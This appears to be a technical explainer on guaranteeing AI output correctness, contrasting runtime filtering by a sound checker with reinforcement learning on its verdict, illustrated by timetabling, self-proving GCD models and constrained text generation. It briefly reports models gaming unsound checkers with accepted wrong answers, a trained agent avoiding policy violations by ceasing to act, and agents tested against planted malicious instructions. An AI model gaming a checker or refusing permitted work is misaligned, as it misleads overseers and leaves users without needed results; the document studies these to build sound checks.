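# Filtering outputs with a formal checker versus training on its verdict: where the guarantee lies

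## What a checker certifies and what training on its verdict changes

A formal checker is a program that accepts or rejects an output according to an exactly stated rule. Examples include proof assistants such as Lean, which test every step of a mathematical proof, and program verifiers, which test whether code does what a written specification requires. Generative models can produce many of the things that checkers read, from proofs and code to travel plans. Because these models sample their outputs, the same request can get a correct answer on the first try and a wrong one on the second.

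A developer can use the checker, which much of the literature calls a "verifier", in two ways. *Filtering* means running it on each output while the system is in use and releasing only what passes. *Training on checker reward* means using its verdict, or a more detailed error report, as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to produce passing outputs more often. A developer can do both, but the two support different claims about the finished system. People easily confuse them because the same program returns the same verdicts in each.

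Suppose a conference organiser asks a language model for a timetable with twelve talks, three rooms and four time slots. The *specification* is that every talk appears exactly once, no room holds two talks in one slot, and no speaker has two talks in one slot. The model is the generator, and the checker is a short script that reads the proposed timetable and the list of talks and tests those conditions. With filtering, the system draws a timetable from the model, runs the script, and releases the timetable if it passes. If it fails, the system draws another, up to some limit. If none passes, the system uses a *fallback*, which may be to refuse, hand the request to a person, or run a simpler scheduling program known to be safe. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the core of this procedure as drawing complete outputs until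 the verifier accepts one.

The model will probably also write a friendly note with the timetable, which might mention that Room B has a projector. The script never reads this note, so it is an *unchecked output* and could be wrong even if the timetable passes.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that breaks the specification. It is *complete* if it accepts every output that meets the specification. A checker can have either property without the other. If the script compares speakers' names letter by letter, it will treat "J. Okafor" and "Jane Okafor" as two people and accept a timetable that puts her in two rooms at once, so it is unsound. If it can parse only times written like "14:00", it will reject a valid timetable that contains "2 pm", so it is incomplete, though it may still be sound.

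A checker can confirm that a timetable is valid by reading it, but to confirm the claim "no valid timetable exists for these talks", it would need the model to attach a proof. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, defines completeness and soundness for this case. Completeness means that every true claim has some proof the checker accepts, and soundness means that no false claim does. A complete checker may therefore still reject a true claim if the attached proof is bad. Interactive proofs, in which the checker sends questions to the model, relax soundness slightly. Under the definition in lecture slides from MIT, a wrong output may pass with probability at most δ, a small number fixed in advance.

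Filtering needs a sound checker for its guarantee, meaning one that accepts an output only if it satisfies the specification. Because the system releases only what the checker accepts, every released output then satisfies the specification. This holds whether the generator is a superb model, a poor one or a random string generator.

Compiler researchers worked this out well before language models. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a bug in it can silently turn a correct program into a wrong one. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, considers an unverified compiler followed by a validator, a program that checks after each run whether the machine code still behaves like the source. If the check passes, the user gets the code, and otherwise an error. Leroy shows that when the validator is proven sound, this combination gives a guarantee as strong as a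 proof about the whole compiler. That is attractive when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the validator must reject some correct code that it can't verify. The guarantee still holds, because a wrong rejection leaves the user without code but never lets incorrect code through.

Leroy also points out that a compiler that reports an error on every input satisfies the definition of a verified compiler, "although useless". Likewise, a filtering script that rejects every timetable is sound. It releases no timetables, so the statement "every released timetable satisfies the specification" is true. Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of teaching slides, acknowledges that the system stops whenever the check fails and that its builders have to hope this seldom happens.

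Incompleteness reduces *coverage*, the share of requests for which the system releases an accepted output within its budget. In automated planning, for example, *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) defines a sound verifier that accepts a plan only if each action's preconditions are known facts or follow from known facts by a fixed set of inference rules. The rules are sound but may be incomplete, so the verifier can reject a workable plan whose preconditions are true but which the rules can't derive.

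Coverage also depends on the generator. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) and *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) both describe a loop in which a language model proposes plans and external critics test them. In both papers, the loop's soundness comes from the critics, but its completeness depends on whether the model can produce the right candidates, because even a flawless checker can't approve a timetable that the model never proposes.

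We can rely on an acceptance without trusting the generator, but only if everything else in the argument is right. The *trusted base* is whatever must be correct for an acceptance to mean what it should, and it includes the checker's code and the specification. If Okafor's flight lands at noon and nobody wrote that into the specification, the script will accept a timetable that has her speaking at ten. The guarantee still holds, because the timetable meets the specification, but Okafor won't be there to give her talk.

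### Counting draws and refusals

Let p be the *pass rate*, the probability that the checker accepts one sampled output, and suppose that the draws are independent. With no limit on attempts, the number of draws until the first acceptance follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. That is two draws when p is a half, but impractically many when p is tiny. Botta and colleagues give an extreme example, a generator that picks D binary digits at random when the only acceptable string is all zeros. Then p is 1/2^D, so the expected number of complete strings is 2^D, which is about a million when D is 20.

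Real systems cap the number of attempts. With at most N draws, the share of requests that end in the fallback is (1 − p)^N, the probability that every draw fails. If the timetable model passes one time in five (p = 0.2) and the system allows ten draws, about 11% of requests go unanswered (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). If the model passes nine times in ten and the system allows only two draws, 1% do (0.1^2). The weaker model would need 21 draws to reach 1%. Neither the pass rate nor the cap affects the guarantee on what the system releases.

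The chance of success p varies between requests, but the calculation above uses a single value. A small workshop with no repeat speakers is easy to schedule, and a crowded programme with several is hard. When p varies, putting its average into the formula underestimates the share of requests that go unanswered. Suppose half of all requests have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.2, but after ten draws the system has answered nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so just over 50% of requests go unanswered, not the 11% the formula gives. The error is always in this direction because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p for any N above one.

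Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the milder version of this in real data from language models that made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems shrank far more slowly, as a power law, because some problems had pass rates so close to zero that they stayed unsolved through a very large number of attempts.

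When p is exactly zero, no budget helps. This happens, for example, when a request has no valid answer, such as scheduling five talks by one speaker in four slots. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 100 block-stacking problems with impossible goals. The model correctly called 27% of them unsolvable, but for 54% it produced a complete plan, which was necessarily wrong. A sound checker would reject all of those plans and any further plans the model produced, so the system would end in its fallback without being able to tell the user why.

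Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the model in a loop with a sound verifier, for at most ten rounds. On 110 hard but solvable block-stacking problems, the share solved rose from about 24% to 98.2%. On 200 trip-planning problems, it rose from 4% to only 15.5% after four rounds, when they stopped because the bill had reached $535. Each round fed the verifier's criticism back to the model, so the draws were not independent and (1 − p)^N is only a rough guide here. Both systems had the same guarantee on the answers they released, but the trip-planning system left more than four in five requests unanswered.

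### What training supports

The same script can also be used in training. The model proposes timetables, the script scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that accepted timetables become more likely. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) states the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected reward over prompts from a dataset and outputs that the model samples for them. A deterministic checker can supply the reward. Because the objective is an average, a model can improve on it by raising its acceptance rate from 70% to 95% on small workshops while staying at zero on large festivals.

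Training on the script's verdict changes the model's pass rate, but once training ends, the script no longer checks outputs unless someone also installs it as a filter. A developer who filters can claim that *every released output satisfies the specification*, while one who only trained the model can claim that *on inputs like those tested, the model complies at about this rate*. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) says that average accuracy gives "no guarantee for any fixed input", so it can't assure the organiser that the output for their particular conference complies.

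Checker errors also have different effects in training than in filtering. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) distinguishes false positives, where the checker accepts a wrong output, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. In a filter, a false negative requires another draw. In training, it also pushes the model away from a correct answer, and a false positive rewards a wrong one. Some checkers produce false positives by design because their checks are only partial. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that failing a partial check is reliable evidence of an error, but passing them all does not certify the output.

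Training on a checker's verdicts can raise the pass rate substantially. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trained a software agent on the verdicts of a gate, a checker built from a written policy that inspects each action the agent tries to take. The tests exposed the agent to planted malicious instructions. On tasks held out from training and with the gate switched off, the share of runs containing a forbidden action fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, which still leaves about one run in ten in violation. Training can also produce an agent that avoids violations by not acting, much as a filter can avoid them by rejecting everything. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, completion fell from 64.3% to zero in one training run.

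What if the tests turn up no failures at all? Let q be the unknown probability that the trained model fails on a request, and run n independent tests. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − q)^n. If q were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck, so the sensible thing is to ask how large q can be before the luck becomes implausible. Taking 5% as the cut-off means solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives

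q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, the bound is roughly 3/n once n is more than a few dozen. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version, which has 0.025 in place of 0.05 and is slightly higher, to repeated samples from one fixed prompt. For a claim about users in general, the test requests have to vary as users' requests do.

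With no failures in 300 timetables, the bound on the failure rate is just under 1%. The expected number of failures in use is the failure rate times the number of requests (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so a 1% rate over a million requests means 10,000 broken timetables. The test results are consistent with any number from zero to about 10,000. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

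The bound also requires that requests come from the same source as the tests, independently of one another. If the 300 tests were all small workshops, they provide no evidence of how the model handles a festival with 200 talks, and little evidence of how it handles requests a user chooses in order to break it. A developer who retrains the model until those same 300 tests pass also loses the bound, because the tests are no longer a fresh sample. The filter's guarantee has no such condition. The system may give no answer to a strange request, but every answer it releases has passed the check.

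### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

The term "rejection sampling" can refer to either filtering or training. It comes from statistics, where it means drawing samples from a convenient distribution and discarding those that don't fit the intended one. Botta and colleagues use it for filtering, in which outputs are drawn and checked until one passes, and the model stays unchanged. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses it for a training method in which the developer generates many outputs, keeps those that score best and fine-tunes the model on them, that is, trains it further to imitate them. In Lambert's usage, the scorer is normally a learned reward model, but a formal checker can be used instead.

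That second method belongs on the training side, even though a checker has approved every training example. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) took 24 block-stacking plans that a language model had produced in its slow reasoning mode and an independent plan checker had accepted, and fine-tuned the same model on them to answer quickly without the reasoning. On 80 new problems, with one attempt each, the number of accepted plans rose from 1 to 57. The other 23 plans were incorrect, although all 24 training examples were correct. It isn't clear that the checker's selection caused the improvement, because over eight repetitions of the training, plans picked by the checker did not reliably produce a better model than plans the model had picked for itself.

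Salas therefore still uses the checker to decide which plans to accept, and Yu recommends keeping the gate as well. With the gate switched back on, it had to intervene in 39.2% of runs before training and 8.8% after.

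## A model that proves its greatest-common-divisor answers

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. For 212 and 159 it is 53. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to compute GCDs and attach to each answer a short proof that a simple program can check. They call such a model *self-proving*. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. The worst-case guarantee comes from the checker and covers every answer it inspects, while the average-case guarantee comes from training. Finding the GCD of two four-digit numbers doesn't require a neural network, but the task is small enough that we can state both guarantees exactly and measure the gap between them.

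### Checking the answer instead of the program

By 1990 programmers could prove a program correct, test it for bugs or design it carefully, but Kompella and Adleman (1991) pointed out in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* that none of these methods gave a practical way to tell whether a particular computation was right. They took up Manuel Blum's proposal for a *program checker*, which runs alongside a program and judges its output on one input. The checker must answer "correct" if the program is right on all inputs and "buggy" if its output on this input is wrong, though in either case it may err with a small probability that the user chooses. If the program is right on this input but wrong on another, either answer is allowed, so "correct" applies only to this output. A useful checker must also be faster than the computation it checks, since otherwise one could run a second, trusted program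 and compare the outputs.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) brought the idea to wide attention. Its checkers mostly work with programs as already written. A *certifying algorithm* makes checking easier by producing evidence with each answer. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) describe the bug that persuaded two of them to work this way. In 1991 their software library gained a test for whether a network can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that had no crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the code had implemented it incorrectly. They rewrote the program to provide a layout with each "yes" and, with each "no", a piece of the network that provably can't be drawn without crossings.

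Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. In an interactive proof, the evidence can be a conversation between an efficient checker and a powerful but untrusted *prover*. Amit and colleagues, including Goldwasser, used a trained model as the prover.

### One guarantee for the checker, another for the model

Suppose every input x has exactly one correct output. The checker receives x and the model's output y, exchanges some fixed number of questions and replies with the model, and then accepts or rejects. For this exchange, Amit and colleagues state completeness and soundness as follows:

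- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that, for every x, gets the correct output accepted with probability 1.
- **Soundness with error s:** for every x, every wrong y and every prover, the checker accepts with probability at most s.

"Every prover" includes one with unlimited computing power that has read the checker's code. The checker's randomness limits such a prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions a classic example, Freivalds' test of a matrix product. To test whether C is the product of matrices A and B, the checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes much less computation than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. Twenty rounds with fresh vectors bring s below one in a million.

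Completeness guarantees only that some honest prover exists, and the trained model may be nothing like it. Amit and colleagues therefore define *verifiability* as the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer when the input comes from a stated distribution μ. This is the previous section's pass rate, averaged over requests. Completeness and soundness are properties of the checker and hold for all inputs and outputs, while verifiability is a property of the model and holds on average for inputs drawn from μ. If users start sending different requests, verifiability can fall sharply, but soundness doesn't change.

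High verifiability does imply high average correctness. An accepted answer is either right or wrong, so

Pr[accepted] = Pr[accepted and right] + Pr[accepted and wrong].

The first term on the right is at most Pr[right]. The second is at most s, by soundness. If the model's verifiability is b, then b ≤ Pr[right] + s, and therefore

Pr[right] ≥ b − s.

If a model has verifiability 96% and its checker has s = 1%, the model must be right at least 95% of the time on μ. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high verifiability, because a model can give the right answer every time and never produce a valid proof.

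The bound s limits the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher if the model is poor. Suppose a model gives a right answer with a valid proof on 1% of requests and a wrong answer on the other 99%, and s is 1%. The checker accepts the 1% that are right and up to 0.99% that are wrong, so nearly half of what the system releases could be false. Redrawing increases the risk. If the model keeps giving wrong answers to one request, the chance that the checker accepts at least one of 100 draws can reach 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A filter that makes many attempts therefore needs s to be zero or far smaller than one over the number of attempts.

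### The proof for 212 and 159

The GCD checker has s = 0. For the inputs 212 and 159, the model should output 53 together with two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, known as Bézout coefficients. The checker makes two tests:

1. Does 53 divide both inputs? It does: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. Do the coefficients combine the inputs into 53? They do: 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first test shows that 53 is a common divisor, and the second shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so it can't exceed 53. The same argument works for any pair of inputs and any coefficients, since a number that divides both inputs divides every sum of their multiples.

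A wrong answer can fail either test. If the model answers 51, it fails the first test because dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. An answer of 1 passes the first test, since 1 divides everything, but fails the second because every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no coefficients can produce 1. An answer of 106 can pass the second test, since 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 = 106, but it fails the first because it doesn't divide 159. The checker also rejects the correct answer, 53, if the model gives the coefficients 2 and −1, because 2 × 212 − 159 is 265.

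One wrong answer, −53, passes both tests, because it divides 212 and 159 and equals −212 + 159. McConnell and colleagues rule it out by stating the result only for answers that are zero or greater. The rule as Amit and colleagues write it leaves out the sign, so a checker that followed it exactly would accept −53. A third test, that the answer is zero or greater, fixes this. The specification is part of the trusted base, and even one that fits on a single line can leave out a condition.

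The tests take two multiplications, one addition and two divisions with remainder, however long the search for the coefficients took. The checker accepts any valid proof. The coefficients −2 and 3 also work for this pair, because −424 + 477 = 53.

### Two ways to train the prover

*Transcript Learning* teaches the model to imitate an honest prover. A transcript records the full exchange: the answer, any questions from the checker, and the prover's replies. For GCDs the honest prover is the extended Euclidean algorithm, which uses repeated division and also yields the coefficients. The developer draws a pair of numbers, runs the algorithm and stores a transcript such as "212, 159, 53, 1, −1". Each sign, digit or separator in the transcript is a token. For each token the prover wrote, the training program computes the probability that the model would have written the same one, and the direction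 in which to shift the parameters to raise that probability. It adds up these directions, scales the sum by the probability that the model would have written all of the prover's tokens, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. The process then repeats with another pair. The final model uses the average of the parameters over all steps.

This raises the *agreement*, the probability that the model exactly reproduces the honest prover's answer and replies. Agreement can't exceed verifiability, because the checker accepts everything the honest prover writes. But it can be lower, because a model that writes −2 and 3 for our pair passes the checker even though it doesn't match a stored proof that has 1 and −1.

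Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning works under the following assumptions:

- The agreement is a concave function of the parameters, so that climbing steadily can't end on a minor peak.
- The log-probabilities that the model gives to tokens change at a limited rate, L, as the parameters change.
- Some parameter setting of size at most B reaches an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The prover sends at most C tokens in total.

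Then, after 4C²B²L²/ε² or more transcripts, the expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε. With the other quantities fixed, cutting the permitted failure rate from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many transcripts, and doubling the length of the proof takes four times as many. The most limiting assumption is concavity, which doesn't hold for deep neural networks in general, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't predict how their own transformer will do. Even if concavity held, the theorem would cover only the average over μ.

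*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF) trains a model on checker reward and needs no honest prover. The model writes its own answer, and the training program acts as the checker, asking any questions and running the final test on the replies. If the checker accepts, the program adjusts the parameters to make every token the model wrote in that exchange more likely. If the checker rejects, it makes no adjustment. Amit and colleagues show that the average update points exactly in the direction that raises verifiability, so a model that finds −2 and 3 gets full credit. But the model learns only from its successes, so if it passes once in a million attempts, most of the training produces no update. Amit and colleagues therefore start from a model that Transcript Learning has already brought to a reasonable pass rate. They leave a convergence proof for RLVF to future work.

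In the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), one of the four authors, counts the now common "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as an implementation of RLVF, beginning with the language model Tülu 3 in November 2024. But the checkers in that later work "have rarely been provably sound". Without a bound on s, the b − s inequality can't be used to infer correctness from verifiability, and a model could reach a high pass rate by finding wrong answers that the checker accepts.

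### What the training achieved

Amit and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch on GCD problems only. It had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They drew the inputs from 1 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so numbers between 1 and 10 came up about as often as numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. They tested verifiability on 1,000 held-out pairs. The last column below is the difference between the previous two. Because this checker accepts no wrong answers, that difference is the share of pairs the model got right but could not prove.

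| Training | Correct answer | Accepted by the checker | Correct but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proof attempted | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Correctness hardly changes between the three proving models. Nearly all the improvement is in writing valid coefficients, so a user who sees only the GCDs couldn't tell the model that can prove 60% of its answers from the one that can prove 96%.

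The annotations in the last row are intermediate steps of the Euclidean algorithm. For 46 and 39, the algorithm divides repeatedly, gets the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1, and ends with the coefficients −11 and 13 (−11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1). In plain Transcript Learning, the model has to go straight from the GCD to these coefficients. With annotations, the training transcripts also contain the first few division steps, and the model learns to write them before the coefficients. A small program then removes the steps, so the checker verifies only the answer and the proof, not the steps.

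Amit and colleagues asked whether the model was only copying the algorithm's arithmetic. If so, it should fail on any pair that needs more steps than the annotations showed. For each limit on annotated steps, they estimated how many pairs could be solved within it, and the model proved its answers for more pairs than that. It had evidently learned some way to finish the calculation without writing out every step.

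RLVF gained 18 percentage points over plain Transcript Learning, but its single run took a month and four days on one graphics processor. The runs comparing different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each. This strongly favours annotations when an honest prover is available to supply the steps, as it is here. RLVF matters more for tasks without such a prover.

### Running the model without the checker

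Amit and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who needs a correct output for one input in a high-risk setting. She runs the checker on the model's answer. If it accepts, the answer is the GCD, regardless of the model's average accuracy. If it rejects, she can sample again or find a better model.

If Alice uses the best self-proving model without the checker, and her inputs resemble the test inputs, she knows that about 98.6% of the answers are right, and she could infer at least 96% from the verifiability alone. She doesn't know whether any particular answer is right. Without the checker, she would do better with the model that was never trained to prove its answers, which is wrong on about two pairs in a thousand instead of fourteen. The extra training slightly lowers accuracy but gives Alice proofs that can be checked, so it helps her only if somebody checks them.

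The printed proof may even mislead Alice. The model trained on plain transcripts outputs coefficients with its GCDs, and about four times in ten the output fails the check. An invalid answer such as "53, with coefficients 2 and −1" looks as mathematical as the valid version. Alice could do the arithmetic herself, but then she would be checking the output just as the formal checker would.

The average is also a less reliable guide for Alice than it looks, because the test drew its numbers evenly on a logarithmic scale. Both inputs exceed 1,000 in only about one test pair in sixteen. If all the model's errors fell on those pairs, it would get about 22% of them wrong and still score 98.6% overall. If Alice's numbers are instead spread evenly from 1 to 10,000, both exceed 1,000 in 81% of her pairs, and she would get a wrong answer about 18% of the time. This is a constructed worst case, and the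 real errors may well be less concentrated, but Alice can't rule it out from the average alone. More tests from the same distribution wouldn't help, for the same reason that the zero-failure bound doesn't carry over to new kinds of request.

Alice doesn't have to run the checker immediately. A GCD proof is a pair of numbers, so she can store it with the answer and let an auditor test it years later. Proofs that depend on questions are harder to audit later. Amit and colleagues note that such a system is sound only as long as the prover doesn't know the questions in advance. An auditor who finds a stored conversation therefore has to trust that nobody prepared the replies to fit the questions.

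A human checker adds another source of error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who tests a conference schedule by picking one of its J requirements at random. A schedule with a conflict fails that test with probability at least 1/J, however cleverly the model argues for it, but only if the organiser reads the entries correctly. They therefore distinguish how often a properly executed check passes a false claim from how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a tired reviewer more chances to reject a true one.

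### Which tasks have a proof system

Everything above assumes that someone has devised a sound checker for the task. In theory, such checkers exist for a wide range of problems. A theorem from 1990 shows that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time, has an interactive proof with an efficient checker. For mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean provide a ready-made checker.

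However, the theorem puts no practical limit on the prover's computation, while a trained model's computing power is limited. Researchers have therefore looked for *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover also runs in reasonable time. These exist for several broad classes of problem, and they suit Transcript Learning because the developer can run the prover to collect examples. Where no fast prover exists, Amit and colleagues suggest working backwards from the solution. For instance, some cryptographic systems need a prime number p together with the factors of p − 1. Factoring a large p − 1 is hard, so the developer chooses the factors first, multiplies them, adds one and tests whether the result is prime. A model trained on such examples may learn the quirks of the construction and do badly on inputs that arise in other ways.

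The other requirement is an exact definition of a correct output. A task can have many correct outputs, as timetabling does, or accept answers that are close enough, but someone has to specify which outputs count as correct. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) relaxes this requirement a little by studying computations that consult an oracle, an outside source whose answers are taken as given in the proof. The checker must consult the oracle far less often than the size of the task would suggest, and its acceptance of an output is only as reliable as the oracle's answers.

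For tasks that are impractical to specify formally, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trains the checker as well, using examples that people have already labelled right or wrong. The checker is meant to resist being fooled on any input, but it learns from a finite set of examples. Its soundness on a new input therefore depends on how well its training generalises, and the worst-case guarantee in the table no longer applies.

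Amit and colleagues had to train their model for one proof system, and with their current methods a second task would need a second model, even if a sound checker for it were available. Paradise lists as an open problem whether a single model could learn to satisfy a family of checkers if given each checker's rules along with the question.

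## Text that must satisfy a hard constraint

Most writing tasks have many acceptable answers, unlike finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a developer wants every advertisement a model writes to include the product's name, but otherwise wants the model to write as it normally would. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) asked whether training alone could achieve both.

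Their results concern *autoregressive* models, the usual kind of language model, which generate one token at a time. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the system uses these to draw the next token. The probability of a whole output y, written a(y), is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### The ideal distribution

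Let b(y) be the checker's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model that always wrote the same compliant sentence would satisfy the constraint and be useless. Kim and colleagues therefore take as their ideal the model's own distribution, restricted to compliant outputs:

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z.

Here Z is the total probability of all compliant outputs, which is the model's pass rate. Suppose a model writes four possible advertisements with probabilities 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and only the last two contain the name. Then Z is 0.2, and g gives those two probabilities of 75% and 25%, so the first is still three times as likely as the second. Kim and colleagues point out that preserving these ratios protects what the model knows. If the model assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa, and both comply, g keeps the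 ratio at 100.

They measure the distance of p from the ideal g by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(g||p), which is the average of log(g(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from g. It is zero when p equals g and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 means outputs from g are typically about twice as likely under g as under p. Among all distributions p that never break the constraint, g also has the smallest divergence from the original model a, KL(p||a).

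### Why training can't rule an output out

Softmax raises the number e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. The result is always above zero, so every token keeps some probability. Standard fine-tuning changes the scores but can't make any token impossible, so the model can still produce every output it could produce before training. This is true of both reinforcement learning on a checker's reward and imitation of good examples. Some systems drop the least likely tokens when sampling, but they don't check whether a token breaks the constraint, so a forbidden word remains possible if its probability is high enough.

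The probability of failure that remains after training can still be tiny. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes the distribution that training on checker reward aims for. The usual objective gives a reward of 1 for a pass and subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model. Its optimum is proportional to a(y)e^(b(y)/β), so perfect training would multiply the odds of compliance by e^(1/β). For a model that complies 0.23% of the time, perfect training would reduce the failure rate to about 2% with β = 0.1 and to less than one in a million with β = 0.05. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches g.

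Real training doesn't reach this optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the objective heavily penalises the model for producing outputs the target excludes, but hardly penalises it for omitting some that the target includes. The model therefore tends to produce mostly a few kinds of compliant output, and this gets worse as β shrinks.

### Why no efficient model matches every ideal

A model could avoid the softmax problem if it could assign probabilities of exactly zero, but Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues shows that this wouldn't be enough in general. If P differs from NP, as is widely believed, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but hard to find. The theorem shows that, in that case, there are a model a and a constraint b, both quick to compute, for which no efficient autoregressive model has the distribution g. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows at most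 polynomially with the length of the text, as it does for all standard neural language models.

The proof uses strings like this one:

x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 1 1 0

Before the # sign come conditions on true-or-false variables, and after it come proposed values. The first condition requires x1 to be true, x2 false or x3 true. The second requires x1 or x3 to be false. The values 1 1 0 satisfy both conditions, whereas 0 1 0 would break the first. The argument then goes as follows:

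1. Let a be a simple model that gives every string of this form some probability, and let b check whether the values satisfy the conditions. Both are easy to compute.
2. Under g, only strings with working values are possible. A list of conditions can therefore appear only if some values satisfy it.
3. Suppose an efficient model matched g. Anyone could feed it a list of conditions, up to the # sign, and multiply the token probabilities. The result would be positive if the conditions can be satisfied and zero if they can't.
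4. This would quickly solve a problem known to be as hard as any in NP, so P would equal NP.

The theorem shows only that some constraints are hard. If the text must begin with certain words, for example, the developer can get g exactly by starting the model from those words. When a single word is banned, Kim and colleagues know of no way to match g with a neural model, but they don't prove that none exists. The theorem also doesn't rule out a model that always complies but writes only some of the compliant outputs, or one that comes extremely close to g.

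Neither result therefore sets a minimum failure rate. Both are compatible with a trained model that fails once in ten billion outputs, though a developer would need about 30 billion tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

### Training first, then filtering

Filtering the original model's outputs gives exactly g, because discarding the failures leaves the relative probabilities of the other outputs unchanged. But filtering can be slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no limit on how many outputs the system may have to reject before one passes.

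Kim and colleagues combine training and filtering in a method called GUARD. The developer trains a second model, a′, to approximate g, and the system samples from a′ until the checker accepts an output. The filter guarantees compliance, so training only has to make acceptances frequent and keep the distribution of released text close to g.

Their Theorem 2 relates the two aims. Let Z′ be the acceptance rate of a′, and let g′ be the distribution of what the system releases. For a compliant output, g′(y) = a′(y)/Z′, or equivalently a′(y) = Z′g′(y). Substituting this gives

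log(g(y)/a′(y)) = log(g(y)/g′(y)) − log Z′,

and averaging over outputs drawn from g gives

KL(g||a′) = KL(g||g′) − log Z′.

The left side is the trained model's distance from the ideal. On the right, KL(g||g′) is the distortion that remains in the released text, and −log Z′ measures how slow the filter is. Neither term on the right can be negative, so bringing a′ closer to g lowers the upper bound on both.

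A developer can also trade slowness for distortion, or the reverse. The untrained model has no distortion, so its distance from g is entirely slowness. A model that always writes the same compliant sentence passes every time, but its distortion is infinite because it never writes anything else that g allows.

### A required word and a happy ending

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, had to write 30 tokens of text containing the word "amazing". Only 0.23% of its outputs, about one in 435, contained it. GUARD raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, so the system needed 2.4 draws on average. The distortion KL(g||g′) was 0.633, so texts from g were typically 1.9 times as likely under g as under GUARD. By Theorem 2, the distance between the model and the ideal fell from 6.07, all due to slowness, to about 1.51, with 0.88 due to slowness and the rest to distortion.

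Asking the model to include "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, with no training. But the prompted model tended to put the word near the start and write generic text around it. On a measure of similarity between the texts, the ideal scored 0.365, GUARD 0.372 and filtered prompting 0.488. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would miss this loss of variety.

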